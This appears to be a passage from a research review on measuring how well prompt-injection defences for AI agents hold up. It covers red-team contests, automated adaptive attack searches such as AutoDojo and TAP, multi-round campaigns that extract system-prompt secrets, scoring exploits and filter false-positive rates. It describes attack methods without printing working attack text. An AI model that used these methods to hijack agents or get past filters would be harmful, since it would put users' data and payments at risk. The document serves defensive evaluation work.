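The comparison favours the participants, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is good evidence that a large group of motivated people will find weaknesses that one automated run misses, but it doesn't show that a typical expert is better than the search.

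The 100% figure counts any attack that achieved the attacker's goal, although the contest rules also required the agent to complete the user's task. The paper's detailed results include three combinations of model and defence with a success rate of 0.0% per submission. Rounding or the stricter rule could explain these zeros, or the three combinations may not be among the 29.

Success rates per submission can also mislead because participants decide which challenges to attempt and how often. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, but the defence probably didn't make the agent easier to hijack. Participants may also have reused attacks that had worked elsewhere. A contest like this can show whether anyone gets past a defence, but it can't reliably measure how much the defence reduces the attack success rate.

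#### When the attacker exploits the scoring function

An automated attacker searches for text that raises its score, but a higher score doesn't always mean it has hijacked the agent. In the test of StruQ, the attacker had to make the model output a particular phrase, and the score depended on how likely the model was to produce it. The attacker raised its score by filling its text with repetition, because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern. The higher score was therefore not evidence of a weakness in StruQ.

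Such errors make a defence look worse than it is. Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported attacks by hand to make sure that none relied on flaws in the scoring. Attackers can exploit model judges in the same way, and even AgentDojo's code made mistakes in the contest, so human judges reviewed submissions when participants appealed.

A poor scoring function can also make a defence look better than it is. If the attacker learns only that each attempt failed, it cannot tell which texts came close, and its search is little better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues found a related fault in several tests of image classifiers, where even a perfect score would not have guaranteed a successful attack. Developers should publish the scoring function with the ASR, and someone should read a sample of the high-scoring attacks.

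### What other tests found

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences on 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). Their attacker had white-box access to both the agent and the defence. The attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence.

Their results help to separate the effect of adapting an attack from the effect of optimising it. One of the defences blocks text that reads like gibberish, as optimised attacks often do. When this defence protected an agent built on Vicuna-7B, attacks optimised without regard to it succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 76% for attacks optimised to get past it. Adaptation also worked against a filter from Protect AI, which flagged 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adapted ones.

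The study used two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It didn't measure how the defences affected normal work or test them in combination. The attacks were optimised only for the agent's first action. Averaged over the defences, the attacks succeeded about 90% of the time when one harmful action was enough, but only 57% to 68% of the time when the agent had to find private data and then send it. An attacker who optimised for both steps might do better.

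#### The US government's test

CAISI tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, it developed new attacks using some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others it had set aside. The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

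CAISI's attacks worked on tasks that were not used to develop them, and they also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings. An attacker could therefore prepare them on one set of tasks and use them on another. These results address a reasonable doubt about adaptive testing, since a text found through hundreds of attempts on one case may work only on that case, and a real attacker can rarely practise on the victim's exact task.

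#### Public competitions

Gray Swan's first large contest on agents, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), tested 22 models in March and April 2025. It allowed both direct and indirect attacks, so its overall results don't isolate indirect prompt injection. The later contest that Dziemian and colleagues report covered only indirect attacks.

Participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios even against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in that contest. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants showed no sign of running out of ideas, so they would probably have found more successful attacks in a longer contest.

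Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A static test built from attacks on weak models could therefore give a strong model a perfect score. An attacker could also target a product that outsiders can't query by first developing the attack on a more resistant public model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests particularly for models that already resist known static attacks.

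The contest tested models, not complete products. The organisers asked suppliers to switch off their filters, turned off the reasoning mode on most models, and judged each attack only once. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan has since set up a three-week public contest that targets agents in the software their developers deploy. The Beam model's developer is a co-sponsor. The new contest's results should be more useful to buyers, who need to know how the model and its defences work together.

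### Are these attackers too strong?

Few real attackers can see a filter's confidence score or an agent's tool calls after each attempt, and even fewer have the agent's weights. An attack success rate of 96% achieved with such access may not mean much for an ordinary user.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. They accept that a defence can rely on attacks needing a lot of computing power, as ciphers do. But breaking a good cipher would take more than anyone has, while a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors only delays an attacker who can pay for them.

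This is a good reply to a developer who claims to have solved prompt injection. It is less convincing if the developer claims only to have reduced the number of successful attacks on customers, because that number depends on what attackers actually do. An attack success rate of 96% on 80 chosen cases doesn't mean that 96% of malicious emails will succeed.

However, the attackers in these studies often needed much less help than the objection suggests. Contest participants didn't know about the defences, and the search got past MELON in 76% of cases without any information about how MELON worked. When the search succeeded against the defences on AgentDojo, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. Anyone with an account on a public email assistant could make that many attempts in an afternoon, and by attacking their own inbox they could see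 much of what the agent did.

The objection is stronger for a company's internal agent, which outsiders can't open and test. Results from CAISI and from Dziemian and colleagues suggest that outsiders could still use attacks that worked elsewhere. However, they would get little feedback. The developer of such an agent should also test it against attackers who see only what an outsider would see, and publish the results of both tests.

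#### Comparing defences

Another objection, which Nasr and colleagues accept, is that their results can't be used to rank defences. They used different benchmarks for different defences and chose the attack separately for each one, so a defence with an attack success rate of 80% isn't necessarily better than one with 95%.

The eight defences tested on AgentDojo are easier to compare, because they faced the same search on largely the same cases. But Nasr and colleagues left out some attacker goals for the Protect AI filter, which had wrongly flagged the data to be stolen as an attack and removed it. They also left out defences that plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, against which most of the chosen attacks were bound to fail. The study therefore doesn't show that system-level defences fail.

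#### Casual attackers

A filter that a determined attacker can defeat may still stop people who copy an old attack from the internet. Nasr and colleagues accept this, and describe filters as a useful but limited part of a larger defence. If most attacks on a product are copied, blocking them could prevent a lot of harm.

Their results show that this benefit varies between filters. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed template succeeded 30% of the time without a defence, 28% with Model Armor and 26% with PromptGuard, so these two filters hardly stopped even a well-known attack. PIGuard stopped it completely, but cut the share of user tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. A developer who says that a filter is meant for casual attackers should still show that it stops them, and how much it affects the agent's ability to complete user tasks.

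### Why a test cannot prove that a defence holds

To show that a defence fails, a tester needs only one attack that works. To show that it holds, a developer would have to rule out every possible attack, as Athalye and colleagues point out. An experiment can try only some of them. On a given set of cases, and leaving chance aside:

ASR of the attacker tested ≤ ASR of the best possible attacker

prevention rate against the best possible attacker ≤ prevention rate measured

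A defence with a measured prevention rate of 95% would block a better attacker at most 95% of the time on the same cases. The rate against that attacker could be 94% or, as with Meta SecAlign, 4%.

A failed attack is much better evidence for a defence in some tests than in others. Some of the checks that Athalye and colleagues suggest for image classifiers also apply to agents. For example, an attacker with more access should do at least as well as one with less. If an attacker who can see a filter's score succeeds less often than one who can't, the search for attacks is probably at fault, and the developer should fix it before publishing a prevention rate.

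Knowing who tried to break the defence, and for how long, also helps. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers spend time attacking their own defence by hand, because they know best where it might be weak, and then make it easy for others to try. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined show why outside testing matters. Most of their developers had tried adaptive attacks and reported that the defences held, but all thirteen failed when someone else designed the attack.

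## Automated adaptive tests that others can repeat

Outside experts find weaknesses that a defence's own developers miss, but their work is expensive and hard to repeat. If Nasr and colleagues held their contest again, it would attract different people with different ideas. Fixed attacks cost little to run and are the same for every defence, but they are weak. Several teams have therefore automated the adaptive attacker, so that anyone can run the same search against a new defence.

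### How AutoDojo searches for an attack

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) released *AutoDojo*, a test of this kind, in June 2026 and later revised it. Its tasks and tools come from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but a language model writes new attack text for each combination of agent and defence.

The simulated attacker controls some of the content the agent will read, such as a hotel review. They don't know what the user will ask or which defence the agent has, if any, and they learn only how many times an attack worked. A thief trying to redirect payments is in much the same position, because he can count the payments that arrive but not the failed attempts.

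Agents with different requests may all read the same review, so one text has to work on several user tasks. For each attacker goal, the search goes as follows:

1. Run some existing attacks on the defended agent, and rank them by the number of successes.
2. Show the top five to a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests why some worked better than others and writes one new text.
3. Run the defended agent on every user task in which it would read that text, and count how often it carries out the attacker's goal.
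4. Add the text and its score to the ranking, and return to step 2. After six rounds, keep the new text with the highest score.

The score of a text x is:

S(x) = Σ 1[the agent carries out goal g in case c after reading x], summed over all cases c in C

C is the set of user tasks that lead the agent to the text, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. If five tasks lead to the same review and the text hijacks the agent in two of them, the text scores 2. This count ranks texts more reliably than a single result, which may be due to luck.

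Another team can repeat the procedure but won't get exactly the same numbers, because language models' outputs vary from run to run. Ma and colleagues ran the full evaluation only once because of the cost, and they give no ranges, so small differences between their results mean little.

### Fixed and adaptive results side by side

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, using 389 AgentDojo cases from the banking, Slack and travel settings. They left out the workspace setting because agents in a preliminary trial completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's goal in 52.9% of its cases. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, the easiest of the five to hijack. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo.

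| Defence on GPT-4o-mini | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo | Change in clean utility, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | – |
| Reminder (prompt-level) | 39.3% | 40.4% | +2 |
| Spotlighting (prompt-level) | 51.7% | 46.8% | −7 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 54.2% | 49.4% | −4 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% | −23 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% | −19 |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% | −2 |
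| Progent (system-level) | 8.2% | 7.7% | −4 |
| DRIFT (system-level) | 2.6% | 6.4% | −18 |
| CaMeL (system-level) | 0.0% | 0.0% | −40 |
| ROPE (system-level) | 6.4% | 4.4% | −7 |

Clean utility comes from 57 user tasks, so one task is worth almost two points.

A developer who tested only with the fixed attack could claim that PIGuard prevents 100% of attacks, and could claim the same on the other four models. But AutoDojo's texts got past PIGuard in 109 of the 389 cases. DataFilter, a language model that removes planted instructions from tool results, also did much worse against new text. The system-level defences kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 8%. However, the attacker practised against versions of Progent and DRIFT with a cheaper helper model, so an attacker who practised on the real versions might do better.

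PIGuard's 28.0% is also its worst result across the five models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.8% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against PIGuard, but only 1.8% succeeded without a defence. Compared with no defence, PIGuard cut AutoDojo's success rate by 87% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 47% on GPT-4o-mini and 36% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. PIGuard clearly helps, but none of these reductions is close to 100%.

Two of AutoDojo's developers also helped build PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. ROPE is also partly their own work, so its good result needs outside confirmation more than PIGuard's poor one does.

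#### When the adaptive rate is lower

An adaptive attacker should succeed at least as often as a fixed attack, since they could always send the fixed text. Yet several of AutoDojo's success rates are lower than the fixed attack's. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fixed template succeeded 54.5% of the time and AutoDojo's texts 36.2%.

This happens because the search must return a text it has written itself, even if one of the old attacks scored higher. Ma and colleagues set this rule to measure what new text adds. The new texts tend to be subtler than the template, which helps against a filter, but a blunt command often works better where nothing stops it. A real attacker would use whichever text worked, so a reader should treat the higher of the two rates as the minimum.

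A low "adaptive" rate can therefore reflect a poor search. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier automated attacks the same number of agent runs as AutoDojo. Against undefended GPT-4o-mini, the best of the four succeeded 23.1% of the time, less than half as often as the fixed template. The attacks' developers had used larger budgets, and two of the four improved when given their published amount of training. A developer who reports only an adaptive attack on a small budget could make a defence look better than it would against the fixed template.

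### Requests that leave more to the content

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much the request leaves for outside content to decide:

- **Fully specified:** the request contains everything the agent needs, as when a user asks it to change their address and gives the new one.
- **Parameter-open:** the user names the action, but the agent has to find some of the details. A user may ask it to pay a bill, for example, when the amount and the payee are in the file.
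- **Action-open:** the user leaves the action itself to the content, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

| Defence and attack, GPT-4o-mini | Fully specified (127 cases) | Parameter-open (238 cases) | Action-open (24 cases) | All 389 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, fixed attack | 43.3% | 63.9% | 87.5% | 58.6% |
| None, AutoDojo | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard, AutoDojo | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% | 28.0% |
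| Protect AI, AutoDojo | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, AutoDojo | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% | 33.4% |

Protect AI's average rate of 15.4% is about four times its rate on fully specified tasks and a third of its 45.8% rate on action-open ones. The average is far below the action-open rate because only 6% of the cases are action-open. Someone who often tells an agent to deal with whatever is in their inbox would face a risk much closer to 45.8% than to 15.4%, if their agent and attackers resembled those in the test.

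This is probably because these filters look for text that reads like an order. When the user has already asked the agent to do what a list says, an attacker can write an ordinary-looking entry, and the filter has little to detect. System-level defences depend less on the wording. On GPT-4o-mini, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept AutoDojo's success rate at or below 10.1% in every category, although on DeepSeek-v4-Flash the rate against Progent reached 20.8% on action-open tasks.

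The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The 24 action-open cases come from four user tasks, three in Slack and one in banking. Most fully specified cases (91 of 127) come from travel, where attacks were harder whatever the request, so part of the gap may be due to differences between settings. In banking, the only setting with all three categories, AutoDojo's rates against undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash were in the expected order (13.9%, 23.2% and 66.7%), but the last figure comes from a single user task.

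AgentDyn has more action-open tasks, 12 out of 60. The pattern appeared in its GitHub and shopping settings but not in its everyday-assistant tasks, where attacks on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than 66% of the time in every category. Ma and colleagues suspect that the agent took similar steps on all those tasks and so came across the planted text equally often. A developer could test this by writing three versions of the same task that differ only in category.

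### Three success rates for one filter

PIGuard now has three published attack success rates on AgentDojo tasks: 0%, 28% and 71%. The 71% rate comes from the evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues ran.

| | 0% | 28% | 71% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | AgentDojo's template | AutoDojo | Nasr and colleagues' search |
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Cases | 389, from banking, Slack and travel | The same 389 | 80, from Slack, travel and workspace |
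| Scope of each text | Same wording everywhere | One text for several user tasks | A separate search for each case |
| Feedback to the attacker | None | Number of successes | The filter's score and verdict, and the agent's behaviour |
| Budget | None | Six rounds | Up to 800 queries per case |

Only the first two figures share a model and a set of cases, so the rise from 0% to 28% measures the effect of changing the attack. The rise from 28% to 71% combines the effects of at least five differences. One is the model, which had a large effect within Nasr and colleagues' test, where the same search against PIGuard succeeded 49% of the time on GPT-5 Mini.

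The choice of cases also affects the results. Banking accounted for 81 of AutoDojo's 109 successes against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, and Nasr and colleagues left banking out. On Slack and travel, the two settings that both tests used, AutoDojo's success rate was only 11.4%. The gap between the two automated attackers was therefore larger than the headline figures suggest, but it is unclear from these results how much of it comes from the extra feedback, the larger budget or the different model.

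A company that wants to know how PIGuard would perform in its own product should use the figure for the attacker most like the one it expects. The 0% applies to people who copy a well-known attack. AutoDojo's 28% is a better guide for an outsider who can test a few texts and count the results, and the 71% is a better guide for someone who can practise on a copy of the system.

### Longer tests

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much the result depends on the number of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked and defended in all nine pairings. Each pairing had five trials in each of 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 trials. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier replies. The defender began each round with no memory of the previous ones, like an assistant that opens a new session for each email.

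In the first round, the attack success rate was zero against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, it had reached 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and was still rising. A test that stopped after one round would have given prevention rates of 99% to 100%. In the version that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, the 15-round attack success rates ranged from 8.3% to 19.0%.

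An attacker may succeed in later rounds because they have learned from earlier ones or because they have had more tries. To separate the two, Jain and colleagues ran 36 trials with an attacker who could see the earlier rounds and 36 with one who couldn't. Both had 15 attempts per trial. The first attacker succeeded in 13 trials and the second in none, so the successes depended on learning from earlier rounds.

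These scenarios are simpler than AgentDojo's because the defender only produces a structured answer, such as a verdict on a paper or a draft reply, and runs no tools. Eleven of the 21 scenarios involve indirect injection, and most of the others involve attempts to extract private data. The results also depend heavily on the checker. When Jain and colleagues searched the whole response for forbidden text instead of only the main fields, the attack success rate against Opus rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the rate against GPT-5.4 rose only from 9.5% to 10.8%. This change made Opus look less safe than GPT-5.4, when it had previously looked slightly safer.

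Jain and colleagues' test was still sensitive enough to show where a simple prompt-level defence helped and where it didn't. In six of the scenarios, they added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main document. The overall ASR fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In two scenarios where the attacker falsely claimed authority, successful attacks fell from 23 out of 90 to none, but in one that tested whether the defender would reveal a previous user's password, they stayed at 18 out of 45.

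#### What counts as an attempt

Another automated test, by Hofer and colleagues, shows how easily readers can misunderstand the number of attempts. It used 80 pairs of AgentDojo user tasks and attacker goals, with no defence. The best attack on GPT-5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, but on 30% of the pairs it succeeded at least once in four attempts.

Each of those four attempts was a complete search that produced a new attack, and Hofer and colleagues ran each attack six times. The 30% must include some of these repeats, because four single runs with a 4.7% success rate could succeed on at most 18.8% of the pairs. Developers who report success "within four attempts" should therefore say how many times the agent ran in each attempt, including the runs during the search.

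AutoDojo's success rate depends less on the number of rounds, perhaps because it starts from attacks that already work on some agents. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. It had levelled off by the sixth round in banking and Slack, but most of the increase in travel came later. A developer who stops at six rounds would miss that increase, so it's worth publishing the rate after each round.

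#### Five hundred rounds

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran the longest automated campaigns, described in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. In April 2026 they reported more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, one of them undefended. These were direct attacks, in which a user tries to make a chatbot reveal three secrets from its system prompt. The rates therefore don't apply to indirect injection, though the lesson about test length may.

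The attacker sent ten messages per round and revised them according to the replies. After 25 rounds, only the undefended chatbot had revealed everything. In longer campaigns, five defences failed almost completely, after 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277 rounds. The attacker usually made little progress for a long time and then suddenly obtained the secrets. The defence that lasted 277 rounds, which placed security rules at both ends of the prompt, had leaked only a fragment of its instructions in the first 25. Deep and colleagues conclude that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can greatly overestimate a defence, though two of the five defences lasted well beyond 100 rounds before failing.

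Deep and colleagues also report that a filter on the chatbot's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000. This result is weak evidence for the filter. The filter blocks any reply that contains text from the system prompt, and the checker counts a leak when it finds such text, so a filter that works as designed can hardly fail the test. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the checker would miss a secret that the chatbot encoded or spelled out letter by letter.

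Their claim that every defence relying on the model "eventually broke" is also too strong. With the output filter removed, all the other defences combined leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, but the worst leak scored 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so the checker found no secrets in any of them. The combination may have had weaknesses that the checker couldn't detect, but the published results don't show that it broke.

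### The attacker is also a model

How well an automated attack works depends on the search method and on the model that writes the text. Hofer and colleagues compared two methods on undefended agents. TAP uses one language model to write attacks and another to score the agent's response, then keeps the most promising versions. GCG uses gradients to search for text to add around the attacker's instruction.

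On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%, even though only GCG needs access to the model's weights. In a smaller experiment, replacing GCG's gradient with random choices worked about as well. TAP was also faster, taking about 2.4 hours per run on a single processor to find one attack that worked on many tasks, compared with 21.9 for GCG. A developer who reports only that a defence survived a "white-box attack" may have used the weaker method.

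The 45.2% came from TAP with GPT-5 as the attacking model. Replacing it with GPT-5-mini, and changing nothing else, lowered the rate to 10.7%. The same change lowered the rate against GPT-5 as the target from 4.7% to 0.4%. A developer could therefore raise a prevention rate on Qwen3-4B from 55% to 89% just by choosing a cheaper attacking model. The difference was much smaller when TAP wrote a separate attack for each task (44.6% with GPT-5 and 36.6% with GPT-5-mini).

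Attacking models have safety training too, so they sometimes refuse to write attacks. Of the searches with GPT-5-mini that found no working attack, about 47% at first ended with a refusal or an empty text. Hofer and colleagues cut these failures to about 23% by changing the instructions. The model also sometimes wrote an attack that warned the target not to trust it. If a developer counts refusals as failed attacks, the defence will look stronger than it is. Developers should publish the refusal rate and rerun those cases with a model that refuses less often.

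An inaccurate judge guiding the search can also make a target look safer than it is. AgentDojo's code confirmed only 29.4% of the attacks on GPT-5 that TAP's judge rated as successful. The reported success rates come from the code, so they don't include the judge's false positives. But TAP stops once the judge's score is high enough, so some searches may have ended with an attack that didn't work when a few more rounds would have found one that did.

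The result also depended on the attacker in Jain and colleagues' test. Opus as defender lost 14.3% of trials to a copy of itself, 6.7% to Gemini and 2.9% to GPT-5.4. AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard varied less, from 24.9% to 28.0% across three attacking models. This stability is encouraging, but it was shown for only one defence and one target.

### Reusing attacks on another agent

Reusing successful attacks from an automated search to test the next product can save money, but the attacks may work much less often there. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful trials. The replays succeeded 67.2% of the time against the original model but only 11.8% against the other two. The success rate also depended heavily on which model the attacks came from. Attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while those that had succeeded against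 Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

Hofer and colleagues similarly found that attacks transferred poorly between model families. GCG attacks developed on Qwen3-4B succeeded 24% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks may not carry over to new tasks either. General-purpose attacks developed with TAP on three of AgentDojo's four settings worked almost as well in the fourth, travel, on Qwen3-4B, but never succeeded there on GPT-5.

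A low success rate for borrowed attacks is therefore poor evidence that a defence works. Ma and colleagues have published a library of the attacks that AutoDojo found, but running it on a new defence is only a fixed test, because an adaptive test requires a new search against that defence.

### Tuning a defence to the test

Once a test is public and cheap to run, developers can use it while they design a defence. They might train a filter on AutoDojo's attacks, run the test again, and repeat this until few attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues reply that AutoDojo would then search for whatever gets past the new filter. That is a good answer if the developer trains on one batch of attacks, but a weaker one if the developer has repeated the cycle twenty times, because the filter may have learned how one attacking model tends to write under one set of instructions.

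For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against using automated attacks as a target. AutoDojo's search has at least one weakness that a defence could exploit. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacking model each text's PIGuard score and the reason it had failed, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model optimised its texts for getting past the filter, and the agent then ignored them. Either the search uses the extra information badly or the difference is partly chance.

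Developers can guard against tuning by holding back a second attacker, with a different model and search method, until the design is final. Results from Jain and colleagues suggest this would be worth the effort. Against each defender, their three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model alone, although they also had three times as many trials.

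## False positives and lost usefulness

Developers can raise a prevention rate without tuning a defence to any particular attacker. They can simply make it block more, and a test that contains only attacks will reward them for it. Harmless content and the user's own work bear the cost, which developers measure in four ways:

- false-positive rate = harmless items wrongly blocked / all harmless items
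- precision = attacks flagged / all items flagged
- clean utility = user tasks completed with no attack present / all user tasks
- utility under attack = user tasks completed with an attack present / all attacked cases

The false-positive rate gives every mistake equal weight. Blocking an advertisement that the agent didn't need does the user no harm, while blocking an invoice may end the task. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is useful to the person who reads them, but it leaves out the attacks that the filter missed, and it changes with the share of attacks in the data.

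Clean utility is closer to what a user would notice, if the test's tasks resemble the user's, but it leaves out delays and interruptions. Utility under attack is harder to interpret because a task can fail when the attack distracts the agent, when the defence deletes something the agent needed, or when the defence stops the run on purpose. Names for these measures also vary. *SecureGARD* (2026) uses "attack utility" where *ActGuard* (2026) uses "under-attack utility".

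### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent reads a million emails, web pages and files, and 1 in 10,000 contains an attack. A filter detects 99% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

The filter raises about 100 false alarms for each attack it catches, so its precision is about 1%. The 99% and 1% figures are both correct, but precision is low because there are so many harmless items that even a small share of them far outnumbers the attacks.

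In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson applied this argument to software that monitors computer networks for break-ins, and credited the underlying idea to earlier work by Matthews. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the software detected every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

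The general formula, where q is the share of items that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, is:

precision = qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)

The filter above has a precision of 99% if half the items are attacks, 50% if 1 in 100 are, and 1% if 1 in 10,000 are. A developer who tests on equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts could therefore advertise 99% precision to a customer who could find that 99% of the alarms are false. The developer usually can't know a customer's q, but can publish d and f so that the customer can calculate the precision for several values of q.

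Detecting more attacks would barely improve the filter's precision, which would still be about 1% even if it caught every attack. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 50%.

### Small error rates over a long task

An agent may read many items in one task, and one false alarm can be enough to disturb it. If the agent reads 20 harmless items and the filter's mistakes are independent:

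chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 18%

A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless items would therefore disrupt almost one task in five. It would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% to disrupt no more than 1% of such tasks.

As with repeated attacks, the formula overestimates the average if the risk is concentrated. Someone who works in computer security may receive twenty newsletters about attacks, all of which the filter flags, while a florist receives none.

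### Detection at a stated false-positive rate

Most filters give each text a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and flags more harmless text, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Here are two invented filters:

| | Detection at a 5% false-positive rate | Detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
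|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 95% | 60% |
| Filter B | 90% | 80% |

A false-positive rate of 5% would disturb 64% of tasks with 20 items, compared with 2% at a rate of 0.1%. Most people who run an agent would need the 0.1% rate, where Filter B catches many more attacks than Filter A, although Filter A looks better if its developer quotes only the 95%.

Developers can show the whole trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Fomin used the area under this curve (AUC) to measure how well detectors rank attacks above harmless texts. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, object to relying on AUC because a product has to use one threshold, and a detector with a high AUC can still have a badly chosen threshold. On one of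 their two benchmarks, the detector PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 but flagged 89% of the clean texts. On the other, Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 but missed 69% of the attacks.

In *PromptShield* (2025), PromptGuard behaved in nearly the opposite way at its default threshold, detecting 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagging about 3% of harmless texts. The two tests used different texts, and *PromptShield* counted only the filter's "injection" label, although PromptGuard also looks for jailbreaks. A buyer can't infer PromptGuard's false-positive rate on their own email from either result.

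*PIShield* (2025) follows the better practice of plotting false positives and missed attacks over a range of thresholds, for its own detector and three others. But it averages the missed attacks over eight kinds of attack, so a reader can't tell from the curve whether one kind nearly always gets through.

It also takes a lot of harmless text to show that a false-positive rate is low. Attention Tracker flagged none of the 700 clean texts on the first of Jia and colleagues' benchmarks. By the 3/n rule, which applies when a test finds no events, its true rate could still be about 0.4%. That rate would cause a false alarm in roughly 8% of tasks with 20 items.

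### Harmless text that resembles an attack

The kind of harmless text in a test matters as much as the amount. A filter may pass every recipe and weather report but flag an article that explains prompt injection, instructions forwarded by a colleague, or a setup guide that tells the reader to disable a setting and run a command. An agent will encounter all of these in ordinary work, so a test that used only recipes and weather reports would miss these false positives.

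Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a set of 339 harmless texts called NotInject to measure over-defence, meaning the blocking of harmless content because it resembles an attack. They looked for words, such as "ignore", that rank much higher by frequency in known attacks than in ordinary requests. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words unrelated to attacks. The same model then wrote harmless sentences using the remaining words, and people checked the results. One example is a question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. The set has 113 texts with one such word, 113 with two and 113 with three.

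Li and Liu report accuracies. The table converts those for harmless text into false-positive rates.

| Filter or model | Attacks detected | Ordinary harmless texts wrongly flagged | NotInject texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| Fmops | 93.5% | 65.4% | 94.4% |
| Deepset | 91.5% | 65.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge each text | 79.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
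| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The three filters with the highest detection rates flagged nearly all the harmless prompts in NotInject, so those rates are poor evidence that the filters can recognise an attack. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only one of the prompts, but it missed most attacks. A good NotInject score is meaningless without a detection rate at the same threshold, because a filter that flags nothing would score perfectly.

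InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own filter. They trained a first version, fed it every entry in its vocabulary one at a time, and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They then generated harmless texts from those entries and trained the filter again. They claim in their abstract that it beats "the existing best model by 30.8%", but that is a relative improvement in average accuracy over ProtectAI v2, the best open-source rival. InjecGuard's average accuracy was about six percentage points higher than Lakera Guard's and slightly lower than GPT-4o's.

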